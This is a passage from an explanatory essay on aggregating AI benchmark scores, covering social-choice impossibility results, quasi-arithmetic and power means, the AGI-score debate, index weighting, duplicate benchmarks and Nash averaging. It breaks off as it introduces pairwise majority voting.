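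If scores can also be negative, the only continuous rules left that rank an AI model higher whenever it is better on every benchmark are *dictatorships*, in which one benchmark settles every comparison. *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel, 2023) gives a shorter proof, whose central step can be shown with two benchmarks. Suppose one measures profit or loss from trading stocks and the other from trading bonds, so that $(0, 0)$ means breaking even on both. Changing each benchmark's units leaves $(0, 0)$ in place and can turn any profit on stocks with a loss on bonds into any other such result. The rule must therefore rank all such results above breaking even or all of them below it. The same holds for losses on stocks with profits on bonds.

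Suppose both kinds rank below breaking even. Then $(0, -1)$ does too, because some mixed result beats it on both benchmarks. By continuity, $(0, -1)$ ranks below $(-\delta, 0)$ for a small enough loss $\delta$, and by the same reasoning $(-\delta, 0)$ ranks below $(0, -\varepsilon)$ for some small $\varepsilon$. If we now change the unit for bonds so that 1 becomes $\varepsilon$, the first ranking becomes "$(0, -\varepsilon)$ ranks below $(-\delta, 0)$", which contradicts the second. So one kind of mixed result must rank above breaking even, say a profit on stocks with a loss on bonds. That has to hold even for a profit of one cent and a loss of a million dollars. Nebel goes on to show that stocks alone then determine the ranking.

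Separate interval units, which allow each column to be shifted as well as stretched independently, lead to the same result even if all the scores are positive. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) credits this result to the economist Amartya Sen and gives a short argument for it. A comparison of A and B involves only two numbers on each benchmark, such as 0.90 and 0.80 on Q. For any increasing function, however curved, some straight line agrees with it at those two points, so a rule unaffected by all straight-line changes must also be unaffected by all increasing ones. The rule can then use the fact that A leads on Q but not the size of the lead, so Arrow's impossibility theorem applies in full.

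Min-max and z-score results don't depend on the separate interval units of the benchmarks, and no single benchmark determines them. Both methods avoid Sen's result by violating one of its other conditions, independence of other AI models. The swap that D caused is an example of this violation. Fixed references avoid Sen's result differently, because every comparison can use two extra rows of scores that never change, but someone has to choose and defend the references.

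The theorems are less restrictive when an evaluator can defend a common unit, so that a point on Q is worth the same as a point on H. Blackorby and Bossert report that, with three or more benchmarks on a common interval scale, only the plain sum is continuous and strictly monotonic, treats benchmarks equally, and ignores tied benchmarks when comparing two AI models. On a common ratio scale, the same conditions allow a wider family of formulas, including power means.

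## The combining formula: how far strength in one area may offset weakness in another

Once the scores are on a common scale, the formula that combines them determines how much *compensation* is allowed, meaning the degree to which a high score in one area makes up for a low score in another. The plain mean allows a lot, since a point gained on any benchmark cancels a point lost on any other. In the example, B has the highest plain mean because its 0.62 in programming makes up for its 0.10 in hard mathematics. Other averages allow less compensation. A theorem from 1930 describes every average that meets five fairly mild conditions, and these averages differ in how they trade one score against another.

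### Five conditions and the averages that meet them

Andrey Kolmogorov and Mitio Nagumo independently proved the theorem, which concerns a rule $M$ that combines any number of scores into one value. Marichal states the conditions roughly as follows.

1. Continuity: a tiny change in a score makes only a tiny change in the aggregate. A rule that pays a bonus for reaching 0.50 on every benchmark breaks this condition.
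2. Strict monotonicity: raising any score raises the aggregate.
3. Symmetry: the order of the benchmarks makes no difference, which is the property of equal treatment.
4. Agreement on equal scores: an AI model that scores 0.60 on everything gets 0.60.
5. Replacement: if each score in a group is replaced with the group's own mean, the aggregate stays the same.

In symbols, with $m = M(x_1, \ldots, x_k)$, replacement requires

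$$M(x_1, \ldots, x_k, y_1, \ldots, y_l) = M(\underbrace{m, \ldots, m}_{k}, y_1, \ldots, y_l).$$

For example, A scores 0.90 on Q and 0.40 on P, and the plain mean of the two is 0.65. Replacing both scores with 0.65 makes A's three scores 0.65, 0.65 and 0.20, and their mean is still 0.500. Replacement is a strict form of decomposability because the same rule has to work within each group and across the whole table.

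The theorem says that a rule meets all five conditions exactly when there is a continuous, strictly monotonic function $f$ with

$$M(s_1, \ldots, s_n) = f^{-1}\!\left(\frac{f(s_1) + \cdots + f(s_n)}{n}\right).$$

The rule converts each score with $f$, takes the plain mean, and converts that mean back. This gives the plain mean of the scores if $f(s) = s$, the geometric mean if $f$ is the logarithm, and the harmonic mean if $f(s) = 1/s$. If $f$ is the log-odds, the combined scores in the example are 0.534 for A, 0.504 for C and 0.473 for B.

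The proof in *N-ary quasi-arithmetic means and families without regularity* (Kiss and Shulman, 2026) shows why such general conditions leave only one type of formula. Suppose AI models score either 0 or 1 on every benchmark, and let $\psi(p/q)$ be the aggregate for a model that scores 1 on $p$ of $q$ benchmarks. For this definition to work, two out of four must give the same aggregate as one out of two. It does, because the scores 0, 1, 0, 1 form two pairs with the same mean $m$, so replacement turns them into $m, m, m, m$, and the aggregate of four equal scores is $m$. Strict monotonicity ensures that $\psi$ increases with $p/q$.

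Suppose an AI model has two scores, $\psi(1/4)$ and $\psi(3/4)$. By the argument just given, writing each score four times leaves the aggregate unchanged. We can then use replacement in reverse to change the four copies of $\psi(1/4)$ into 0, 0, 0, 1 and the four copies of $\psi(3/4)$ into 0, 1, 1, 1. Four of the eight scores are now full marks, so the aggregate is $\psi(1/2)$, and 1/2 is the plain mean of 1/4 and 3/4. The same steps work for any fractions. The rule therefore takes the plain mean of the shares of full marks, and $f$ is the function that converts each score into its share.

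There could still be gaps, meaning scores that correspond to no share. Kolmogorov and Nagumo ruled gaps out by assuming continuity, but Kiss and Shulman showed that the other four conditions already do so. A single gap would produce uncountably many separate intervals within the range of scores, and the number line can contain only countably many.

The proof also suggests a practical way to choose $f$. An evaluator can ask what score, if earned on every benchmark, would be as good as full marks on half of them and zero on the rest. If the answer is 0.50, the evaluator should use the plain mean. An answer of 0.25 allows less compensation, and the function $f(s) = \sqrt{s}$ gives that result.

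Strict monotonicity is the only one of the five conditions that excludes the minimum. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical book on measures of diversity, calls the theorem inadequate for its purposes because it covers only strictly increasing means. For two scores, Aczél showed in *On Mean Values* (1948) that dropping symmetry changes the formula only by allowing the scores to have unequal weights.

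### From the general formula to the power means

The theorem still allows any continuous, strictly monotonic $f$. Another condition, *scale invariance*, narrows the choice a great deal. It requires that multiplying every score by the same positive number $r$ multiplies the aggregate by $r$:

$$M(rs_1, \ldots, rs_n) = r\,M(s_1, \ldots, s_n).$$

Switching the whole table from fractions to percentages, for example, should multiply the aggregate by 100 and do nothing else. Under this condition, $f(s)$ and $f(rs)$ must produce the same mean. Aczél showed that two functions produce the same mean only if one is a stretched and shifted version of the other, so

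$$f(rs) = \alpha(r)\,f(s) + \beta(r)$$

for some numbers $\alpha(r)$ and $\beta(r)$. Up to stretching and shifting, the only continuous, strictly monotonic solutions are the logarithm and the powers $s^p$. For positive scores this leaves the *power means*,

$$M_p(s) = \left(\frac{s_1^p + \cdots + s_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p},$$

with the geometric mean filling the place of $p = 0$.

*Shift invariance* requires that adding the same amount to every score adds that amount to the aggregate. According to Marichal, only the arithmetic mean satisfies both. The geometric mean of 0.20 and 0.80 is 0.40, but if both scores rise by 0.10, it becomes 0.52, not 0.50. Shift invariance is appropriate when the zero point of the scale is arbitrary, while the other power means need a zero point that has the same meaning on every benchmark.

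Normalising and combining therefore can't be chosen separately. Subtracting a constant from every score on one benchmark doesn't change the order under an arithmetic mean, but it can under a geometric one. An AI model that scores 0.26 on the four-option questions gets 0.013 after the correction for guessing, which cuts its geometric mean over three benchmarks by 63%. Z-scores can be negative, so a geometric mean of them may not exist. Min-max scaling is worse, because it gives the lowest scorer on each benchmark a zero. In the example, C is lowest on Q, A on P and B on H, so after min-max scaling all three have a geometric mean of zero.

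### What each exponent charges for a weakness

The exponent $p$ sets the rate at which one score can replace another. Suppose an AI model loses a very small amount on benchmark $i$. Differentiating the formula shows that, to keep its aggregate, it has to gain

$$\left(\frac{s_j}{s_i}\right)^{1-p}$$

times that amount on benchmark $j$. The rate is always 1 under the arithmetic mean. Under the geometric mean it is the ratio of the two scores, and under the harmonic mean it is the square of that ratio. B's score on P is 6.2 times its score on H, which gives the rates in the third column below.

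| Rule | $p$ | Gain on P that offsets a loss of 1 on H, for B | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic mean | 2 | 0.16 | 0.580 | 0.587 | 0.528 | B, A, C |
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.503 | B, C, A |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 6.2 | 0.416 | 0.367 | 0.477 | C, A, B |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 38 | 0.348 | 0.233 | 0.451 | C, A, B |
| Minimum | −∞ | No gain is enough | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.310 | C, A, B |

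Switching from the plain mean to the geometric mean thus moves C ahead of B into first place. A smaller change is enough, since C already leads at $p = 0.96$. The rates hold only for very small changes, and larger losses take more to offset than the rates imply. If B drops from 0.10 to 0.09 on H, even full marks in programming can't restore its harmonic mean.

Lowering the exponent of a power mean makes the rule stricter, and every AI model's combined score either falls or stays the same. Exponents above 1 favor uneven results. They have fewer obvious uses, but someone checking whether an AI model can do any one of several dangerous things might reasonably look at its highest score.

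The stricter rules can also ignore large differences in scores. Because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, an AI model with 0.90, 0.80 and 0 ties with one that has 0.10, 0.10 and 0. The minimum ignores every score except the lowest, even when none is zero. C could fall from 0.70 to 0.31 on the questions and from 0.50 to 0.31 in programming without changing its combined score. Evaluators can replace zeros with a small positive number before taking the geometric mean, but as with clipping for log-odds, the choice of number can determine much of the result. This happened in a dispute over how to score progress towards human-level AI.

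### The AGI score and the coherence measure

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive breadth and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its ten ability domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built from more than a century of data on human tests. Each domain is worth up to 10 points, and the points add up to an AGI score from 0 to 100. This score equals the arithmetic mean of the ten domain scores when each is rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

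| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores describe two AI models that newer ones have long since overtaken, although the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed no others in August 2026. Researchers still use the scores; for example, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) takes its machine abilities from the same ten domains.

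The zero for memory storage soon drew criticism. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) imagined an AI system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage. The speed score adds 9 points to the total, yet it is hard to call a system generally intelligent if it retains nothing from one session to the next. Reynolds presents this as a problem with equal weights, but a larger weight on memory would only increase the number of points lost for the missing ability. With an arithmetic mean, points from other domains can still make up for part of that loss.

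Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, went after the formula itself. The paper argues that abilities depend on one another, as reasoning does on working memory, so a severe weakness in one limits what the whole system can do. Instead of choosing one exponent, it computes the power mean for every exponent from −1 to 1 and averages the results:

$$\text{AGI}_{\text{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p(s)\,dp.$$

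| Exponent | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic) | 27 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| 0 (geometric) | 0 | 16 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (harmonic) | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the range | 7 | 24 |

(The paper starts from a total of 58 for GPT-5, where Hendrycks and colleagues give 57.)

GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be 0. It is 16 because Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive floor, described as a minimal detectable competence. The paper's stated floor of 0.000001, on a scale from 0 to 100, would make the geometric mean about 10. The printed 16 fits a floor of 0.0001. With the domain scores in the table above, a floor of 0.01 would give 24, and a floor of 1 would give 39. Nobody can measure memory finely enough to choose between these floors, so the geometric mean of 16 is not very informative about GPT-5.

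The average over exponents is less sensitive to the floor, but it depends on the range of exponents. When one domain is zero, every exponent from −1 to 0 gives a power mean of zero, apart from the effect of the floor, so half the range adds almost nothing to the score. An AI system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would have an arithmetic mean of 90 but a coherence score below 40. Averaging from 0 to 1 instead would nearly double GPT-5's score of 24. The paper defends its range as a moderate one that penalises imbalance without letting a single weak domain determine the whole score. That is reasonable, but other ranges would be reasonable too.

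Fourati also cites GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual reasoning puzzles, as outside evidence. They ranged from about 10% to 18% depending on the version, which is closer to 24 than to 58. I am wary of this argument because the percentage depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles, and an easier set could have given a score near 58.

The two sides disagree more about partial progress towards AGI than about AGI itself. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a system can't meet the ten-domain definition by excelling on a favourable subset. Each domain contributes at most 10 points, so a total of 100 requires full marks in all ten, and every power mean reaches 100 in exactly that case. The choice of formula therefore matters only below 100, where a system can have an arithmetic mean of 90 despite scoring zero in one domain.

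### When strength should offset weakness

How far strength in one area should offset weakness in another depends on how people will use the AI model. Suppose a company will send its chosen model equal numbers of four-option questions, programming tasks and hard mathematics problems, and each correct answer is worth the same. The expected share of correct answers is the arithmetic mean of the model's three scores, so the company should choose B.

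Now suppose that every project has three steps, one of each kind, and fails if any step fails. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing a project is the product of the three scores. This is 0.109 for C, 0.072 for A and 0.050 for B, the same order as under the geometric mean. If the AI model can instead retry each step until it succeeds, with the same chance every time, the expected number of attempts is the sum of $1/s$ over the three steps, where $s$ is the score for each step. C needs 6.7 attempts on average, A 8.6 and B 12.9, the same order as under the harmonic mean. The assumption that the chance is the same on every retry is often doubtful, since an AI model may fail the same problem every time.

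Some benchmarks use different formulas at different levels for reasons like these. *CrypFormBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can write formal descriptions of cryptographic schemes for verification software to check. Each task's score is the harmonic mean of the share of files that the software can analyse and the correctness of those files. One AI model produced analysable files only 5% of the time, but all of those were correct. The harmonic mean gives it 9.5 out of 100, where an arithmetic mean would give 52.5. The lower score seems right, because a correct description is useless if the software can't read it. The overall score is a weighted arithmetic mean of the five task scores, so a model that gets zero on one task loses only that task's share.

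The first objection to strict formulas is that a low score can come from a hard benchmark. All three AI models in the example do worst on H, and the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum all rank them exactly as H alone does. This penalises B for a weakness in mathematics only if 0.10 on H is a worse result than 0.62 on P, and we can't tell that from the raw scores. The AGI score partly addresses this problem because its domains share a human standard.

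Most collections of benchmarks have no such standard. Fourati also applied the coherence measure to 17 published benchmark results, including two mathematics competitions. GPT-5.1 scored 94% on AIME 2025 and 1% on the much harder MathArena Apex. The measure counts this gap as an imbalance between abilities, although much of it surely comes from the difference in difficulty.

Another problem is that the score depends on how subtests are grouped into areas. GPT-5's 3 points for speed came from full marks on three subtests (reading, writing and arithmetic) and zeros on the other seven, which include reaction times. If reaction time were a domain of its own, GPT-5 would have a second zero. Fourati recalculated the domain scores with geometric means of the subtests, and on-the-spot reasoning fell from 70% to 19%, while speed fell from 30% to almost zero. Fourati concludes that the original domain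 scores are inflated and that even 24 is an upper bound. But the same method can be applied to single questions, each marked 0 or 1, and then anyone who makes one mistake gets a geometric mean of zero. Anyone who uses a strict formula therefore has to justify the level of detail at which they apply it.

Economists had a similar argument over the United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. Until 2010 the index was an arithmetic mean of the three, so a country could fully offset poor health with higher income. The programme then switched to a geometric mean to limit this.

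In *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, the economist Martin Ravallion objected that the change had greatly reduced the implicit value of a longer life in poor countries relative to rich ones. If a poor country scores 0.60 on health and 0.15 on income, a gain of 0.01 on income offsets a loss of 0.04 on health under the geometric mean. In a rich country that scores 0.90 on both, the same gain offsets a loss of only 0.01. Ravallion warned that a poor country whose health system was collapsing could still rise in the index if its economy grew a little. He thought a different formula could have limited how far one area offsets another while largely avoiding this result, and he asked the index's makers to state their trade-offs openly.

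Makers of AI indices could do the same. A reader told that B would need 6.2 extra points in programming to offset one lost point in hard mathematics can judge whether that rate suits their purpose. This is difficult to judge from the term "geometric mean" alone.

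## Weights, task families and duplicate benchmarks

In a weighted mean, the ratio of two benchmarks' weights determines how many points on one offset a point on the other. If programming has twice the weight of mathematics, one point in programming offsets two in mathematics. Evaluators set weights even if they never write them down, because leaving a benchmark out gives it a weight of zero, and including two similar ones doubles the weight of whatever they both test.

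After the correction for guessing on Q, the sums over Q, P and H were 1.467 for A, 1.453 for B and 1.410 for C. If the evaluator adds a second programming benchmark that turns out to be a copy of P, the sums become 2.073 for B, 1.910 for C and 1.867 for A, so A falls from first place to last. Copying H instead puts C first with 1.720, and copying Q keeps A first. Each developer could therefore take or keep first place by persuading the evaluator to add another benchmark like the one on which its AI model outscores the other two.

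### Pooling tasks and averaging by family

One defence is to average within each task family first and then average the family scores. Pooling all the tasks and counting each one equally gives large families more weight. Suppose Q has 100 questions, P has 300 tasks and H has 100 problems, and each is its own family. Averaging the family scores gives 0.489 for A, 0.484 for B and 0.470 for C. Pooling the 500 tasks gives 0.539 for B, 0.482 for C and 0.453 for A.

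If family $k$ has $n_k$ tasks and a mean score of $f_k$, and there are $K$ families and $N$ tasks in all, the two results are

$$\text{pooled mean} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N} f_k, \qquad \text{family average} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k.$$

Both are decomposable, but the pooled mean can be calculated from the family scores only if the family sizes are also known. A reader who knows that A scored 0.867, 0.400 and 0.200 can't calculate its pooled mean of 0.453 without also knowing that P has three times as many tasks as each of the other families. The replacement condition in Kolmogorov and Nagumo's theorem accounts for group size, because the group's mean replaces every score in the group and so counts once for each score. The family sizes also have to be the same for every AI model, which they aren't if some models skipped some tasks.

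Pooling tasks, which gives larger families more weight, makes sense when the mix of tasks matches what users will bring. More often, family sizes reflect how much work the tasks take to create. Factual questions are quick to write by the thousand, while a realistic software task may take an expert days to build and check, but that doesn't make factual questions more important.

Averaging by family also limits the damage from duplicates. If the evaluator puts the copy of P in the programming family, the family scores don't change and the order stays A, B, C. If the family also contains a different programming benchmark, the copy takes some of that benchmark's weight but none from Q or H. This works only if the evaluator recognises the copy. If the evaluator puts it in a new family called "agents", programming again gets double weight.

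### The Artificial Analysis index

The four categories in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index serve as task families. The weights below come from Artificial Analysis' methodology page for version 5.0.1, current in November 2026. The last column shows the weight each evaluation would have if every task counted equally.

| Category (25% each) | Evaluation | Tasks | Weight | Weight by number of tasks |
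|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 91 | 15% | 1.8% |
| | AutomationBench-AA (work across business apps) | 657 | 5% | 12.7% |
| | GDP.pdf (long professional documents) | 100 | 5% | 1.9% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to open-source software) | 132 | 15% | 2.6% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in a computer terminal) | 66 | 10% | 1.3% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (research workflows) | 70 | 15% | 1.4% |
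| | CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 40 | 10% | 0.8% |
| General | AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 3,000 | 15% | 58.2% |
| | HLE-Diamond (expert-level questions) | 1,000 | 10% | 19.4% |

Pooling would turn the index into something close to a quiz, with 78% of the weight on the general category and 2% on science. The chosen weights have the opposite effect on single tasks. One physics problem carries 0.25% of the index, while one AA-Omniscience question carries 0.0033% through its accuracy component, so the physics problem counts 75 times as much. (AA-Omniscience's other 5% rewards AI models for not giving wrong answers.)

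The weights have changed several times in 2026. Version 4.0, released in January, gave 25% to each of four categories (agents, coding, general, and scientific reasoning). In June, version 4.1 raised agents to 34%, cut general to 18%, and gave the other two 24% each. In October, version 5.0 restored equal category weights and renamed the agents category "knowledge work". It also removed four evaluations, added three, moved GDP.pdf from the general category to knowledge work, and halved that evaluation's weight.

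Mistral Large 4's four category scores average 26.05. Applying the June weights to the same scores would give 27.17, so the weights alone account for a difference of about one point. Raschka keeps the totals from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 in separate fields because a difference between versions may reflect a change in the tests as well as in the AI models.

Equal category weights are only a default. Artificial Analysis can base the weights in its finance and accounting index on the work people do in that field, and gives 30% to agentic knowledge work and 25% to business knowledge. "Intelligence" in general has no such body of work, so the general index has no comparable basis for its weights.

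### Sharing weight among near-copies

A family has a hard border. A benchmark that tests both programming and physics has to go on one side or the other, and moving it across can change its weight a good deal. Berriaud and Wattenhofer replace the borders with distances. The designer places the benchmarks in a space where similar ones lie close together, and a formula turns their positions into weights that add up to 1. Berriaud and Wattenhofer ask for five properties:

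- Positivity: every benchmark gets some weight.
- Symmetry: benchmarks with interchangeable positions get equal weights. If all of them are equally far apart, all the weights are equal.
- Fairness among near-copies: two benchmarks that lie very close together get nearly equal weights.
- Continuity: moving the benchmarks slightly changes their weights only slightly.
- Locality: adding a near-copy of one benchmark hardly affects the weights of benchmarks beyond a certain distance from it.

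Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that symmetry and fairness conflict with another natural requirement, that a cluster of near-copies should together get the weight a single benchmark would have had in their place. Suppose the table contains H and three nearly identical programming benchmarks, P1, P2 and P3, so that programming should get half the weight. If the three are equally far from one another, each gets 1/6. But if P2 and P3 are much closer to each other than to P1, they count as near-copies within the cluster, so P1 gets 1/4 and P2 and P3 get 1/8 each. P1 then has twice the weight of P2 however close P1 and P2 are, which violates fairness. Berriaud and Wattenhofer keep fairness and settle for locality, which limits changes in the weights of benchmarks far from the copy but allows some change near it.

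Their formula works like a vote. Draw a ball of radius $r$ around each benchmark, and let every point inside at least one ball cast one vote, split equally among the benchmarks whose balls contain it. A benchmark's weight is its share of all the votes:

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{\mu(B)} \int_{B_r(x)} \frac{dz}{\text{number of balls containing } z},$$

where $B_r(x)$ is the ball around $x$ and $\mu(B)$ is the volume that all the balls cover together.

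If Q, P and H lie at 0, 5 and 10 on a line and the radius is 1, the balls are intervals of length 2 that don't overlap, so each benchmark gets a third of the weight. Suppose someone then adds a near-copy of P at 5.1, on which every AI model scores the same as on P. The two programming intervals together cover a length of only 2.1, because they mostly overlap. Q and H now get 0.328 each, and P and its copy get 0.172 each. The order is again A, B, C, as it was before anyone added the copy.

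The result depends on the distance, though. If the designer puts the copy at a distance of 5.2, the programming pair's joint weight rises from 0.344 to 0.355, and B overtakes A. Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the choice of distance to the user and point to research on transfer learning, which already has several measures of task similarity. A designer could compare the content of the tasks, or call two benchmarks similar when AI models' scores on them rise and fall together. BBH and MMLU-Pro rank AI models almost identically, so they would be near-copies by their scores but perhaps not by their content. Distances based on scores also make the weights depend on which AI models are in the table, so adding a new model could change the order of two old ones.

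The designer also has to choose the radius, but can average the weights over a range of radii instead of picking one. An exact calculation may require a number of regions that doubles with every added benchmark, but sampling random points gives a good approximation.

### Weights from a game

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, which takes benchmark weights from an imaginary two-player game and needs no measure of distance. One player chooses a mix of AI models to make the score high, and the other chooses a mix of benchmarks to make it low. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing its own mix. If there are several equilibria, the method picks the one that spreads the weight most evenly. The benchmark player's mix in that equilibrium supplies the weights, and each AI model's rating is its weighted average score.

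The result depends heavily on the normalisation. With the guess-corrected scores, every AI model does worst on H, so the benchmark player puts all the weight on H and the overall ranking is just the ranking on H. Min-max scaling gives a less trivial game.

| | Q | P | H | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
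| Weights when A, B and C play | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | |
| Weights when only A and B play | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.68 | |

All three AI models tie. Adding a copy of P changes nothing, because the benchmark player can only divide P's weight between the two copies, which leaves every average the same. This exact duplicate-proofness also holds for copies of AI models.

In exchange, the method loses independence of other AI models. The last row of the table keeps the same scaled scores but removes C from the game, and the weight on Q drops from a third to zero. C is the only AI model that does badly on Q, so without C the benchmark player has no reason to choose Q. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and recommend the method for a diverse set of AI models. They also warn that equilibria can change abruptly. In one of their examples with three AI systems, an arbitrarily small change in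 the results moves the weight from an even split between two systems to just one of them.

Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 players, mostly AI systems but including one human, on 54 Atari games. The human tied for first place with the best AI systems. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that AI had perhaps not yet surpassed people on Atari, since the collection contained too many games that suited AI. They may well be right about the collection, but the tie is weak evidence that the human and the AI systems were equally good, because every player with a positive weight in the equilibrium ties for first by construction, as A, B and C do above.

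*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) raises two further objections. The equilibrium ratings may depend on only a few tasks even when there is plenty of data. And if copying a task can never change the result, an evaluator can't give an important task more weight by repeating it. The second objection applies to any duplicate-proof rule that doesn't allow separate importance weights. Clone-robust weights are easier to adapt because a designer could multiply them by importance weights.

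Duplicate-proofness is most valuable where outsiders can add tasks. In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where visitors submit prompts and compare two AI models' answers. Anyone could raise an AI model's rating by submitting many similar prompts that it handles well. Marris and colleagues argue that this is naturally a game with three players, two choosing AI models and one choosing prompts, whereas Nash averaging works only for two players with strictly opposed interests. Their own method works for any number of players. It finds a stable joint plan and rates each AI model by how much a player would lose, on average, by abandoning the plan and always choosing that model. They prove that copies don't affect these ratings.

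### Stated weight and real influence

If a benchmark has 25% of the weight and every AI model scores 0.95 on it, it adds 0.2375 to every total and doesn't affect the ranking. Similarly, a single task doesn't affect the ranking if every model scores the same on it. When Artificial Analysis moved to CritPt v2, it kept the benchmark's 10% weight but left out 30 of the 70 problems. Seven leading AI models had each solved those 30 on all five attempts, so the problems added the same amount to all seven scores. Leaving them out makes the gaps between these models' CritPt scores 70/40, or 1.75, times as large, so CritPt now affects their ranking 1.75 times as much as the full set would at the same stated weight.

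Scaling has a similar effect. AA-Briefcase produces Elo-style ratings, which Artificial Analysis converts to a number between 0 and 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. At the stated weight of 15%, a lead of 100 rating points therefore adds 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would have added 1.5 points at the same stated weight.

Correlations between components also affect how much each one counts, even when all the components have the same spread. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a dean who rates professors on publications, teaching and administration, standardising the three measures to equal variance and weighting them equally. Publications are uncorrelated with the other two, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7. The squared correlation with the total is then 0.23 for publications and 0.66 for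 each of the others. Because teaching and administration reinforce each other in the total, a professor could fairly complain that research hardly counts.

Paruolo and colleagues measure a component's influence as the share of the index's variance that would disappear, on average, if that component were held fixed. For linear relationships, this equals the squared correlation between the component and the index. In the 2008 Times Higher Education university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had 20% of the weight and an influence of about 0.2, while recruiters' opinions had 10% of the weight and an influence of about 0.5.

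The squared correlation between a benchmark and the total measures how strongly the two vary together, which is different from how much the benchmark contributes. Squaring also hides the correlation's sign. In the guess-corrected example with equal weights, the squared correlation is 0.91 for Q, 0.56 for H and 0.03 for P, but the correlation for H is negative (C is best on H and last overall).

An index maker can choose weights that produce the intended influence. Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, give a formula for standardised components,

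$$w \propto R^{-1} v,$$

where $R$ is the table of correlations between the components and $v$ lists the correlations with the total that the index maker wants, in proportion to one another. For equal influence, the dean should give publications 0.46 and the other two 0.27 each. As the correlation between teaching and administration approaches 1, their weights approach 0.25 each, so two near-copies end up sharing the weight of one component.

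However, the formula can produce negative weights. Suppose one benchmark correlates at 0.8 with each of two others, which correlate at 0.5 with each other. Equal influence then requires weights of −1/3 for the first and 2/3 for each of the others. An AI model that improved on the first benchmark alone would lose points, which violates monotonicity. Paruolo and colleagues studied six well-known indices and found that in most cases no set of non-negative weights could give the components their stated importance.

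For most AI indices, it is probably better to keep the simple weights and publish each benchmark's influence beside them, because the two provide different information. The weights give the exchange rate between benchmarks, whatever the correlations. The influence shows which benchmarks account for the differences among the AI models tested, and it will change when new models are added. A saturated benchmark has no influence, even if given more weight, because the models no longer differ on it. Evaluators can also reweight the benchmarks at random to see how much the ranking depends on the weights, or fit an item response model, which in effect derives weights from the data.

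### Reporting by ability instead

Some evaluators decline to choose weights. More than 80 contributors from 31 institutions built CALAMITA, a collection of tests of AI models in Italian, under the Italian Association for Computational Linguistics. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (Nissim, Croce and colleagues, 2025) describes its 22 challenges with 95 sub-tasks, from translation and summarisation to fairness and code generation. The paper reports results for four AI models and groups the challenges by ability, but gives no overall average.

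Their main reason for not averaging is that an average would hide where each AI model does well and where it fails, which is what they want to study. They encouraged contributors to use metrics suited to each task, so that others could examine performance in detail, and they say that they don't aim to produce an abstract ranking or name a winner. The way CALAMITA grows is also an argument against a plain average. Contributors propose the challenges and can keep adding more, so the number of tests for each ability depends partly on who volunteers. A plain average would give more weight to abilities with more tests, and every new challenge would change the weights.

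Reporting by ability still involves choices, since Nissim and colleagues had to decide which abilities to distinguish and where each challenge belongs. It also leaves the weighting to readers. A translation agency can go straight to the translation results, but someone who wants one AI model for many kinds of work still has to decide how much each ability matters.

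## Combining rankings instead of scores

An evaluator who adds up scores has to decide how much a point on each benchmark should count. The evaluator can avoid that decision by keeping only each benchmark's ranking of the AI models. This treats each benchmark as a voter and the AI models as candidates. Correcting Q for guessing or converting H to log-odds does not change any benchmark's ranking, so the normalisations that produced five different overall orders for A, B and C would all give the same result.

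Rofin and colleagues give another reason for using ranks, which is that people can often tell which of two systems they prefer without being able to say by how much. A rule that uses only the order can still combine such preferences. The drawback is that a lead of 0.001 on a benchmark counts as much as a lead of 0.5.

### Majority, Borda and Kemeny

The three rules from voting theory that come up most often need only the results of pairwise comparisons. For simplicity, we assume there are $n$ benchmarks and $m$ AI models, with no two models tied on any benchmark. Let $n_{xy}$ be the number of benchmarks on which model $x$ scores higher than model $y$.

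*Pairwise majority* puts $x$ above $y$ if $n_{xy} > n_{yx}$, meaning that $x$ wins on more benchmarks than it loses.

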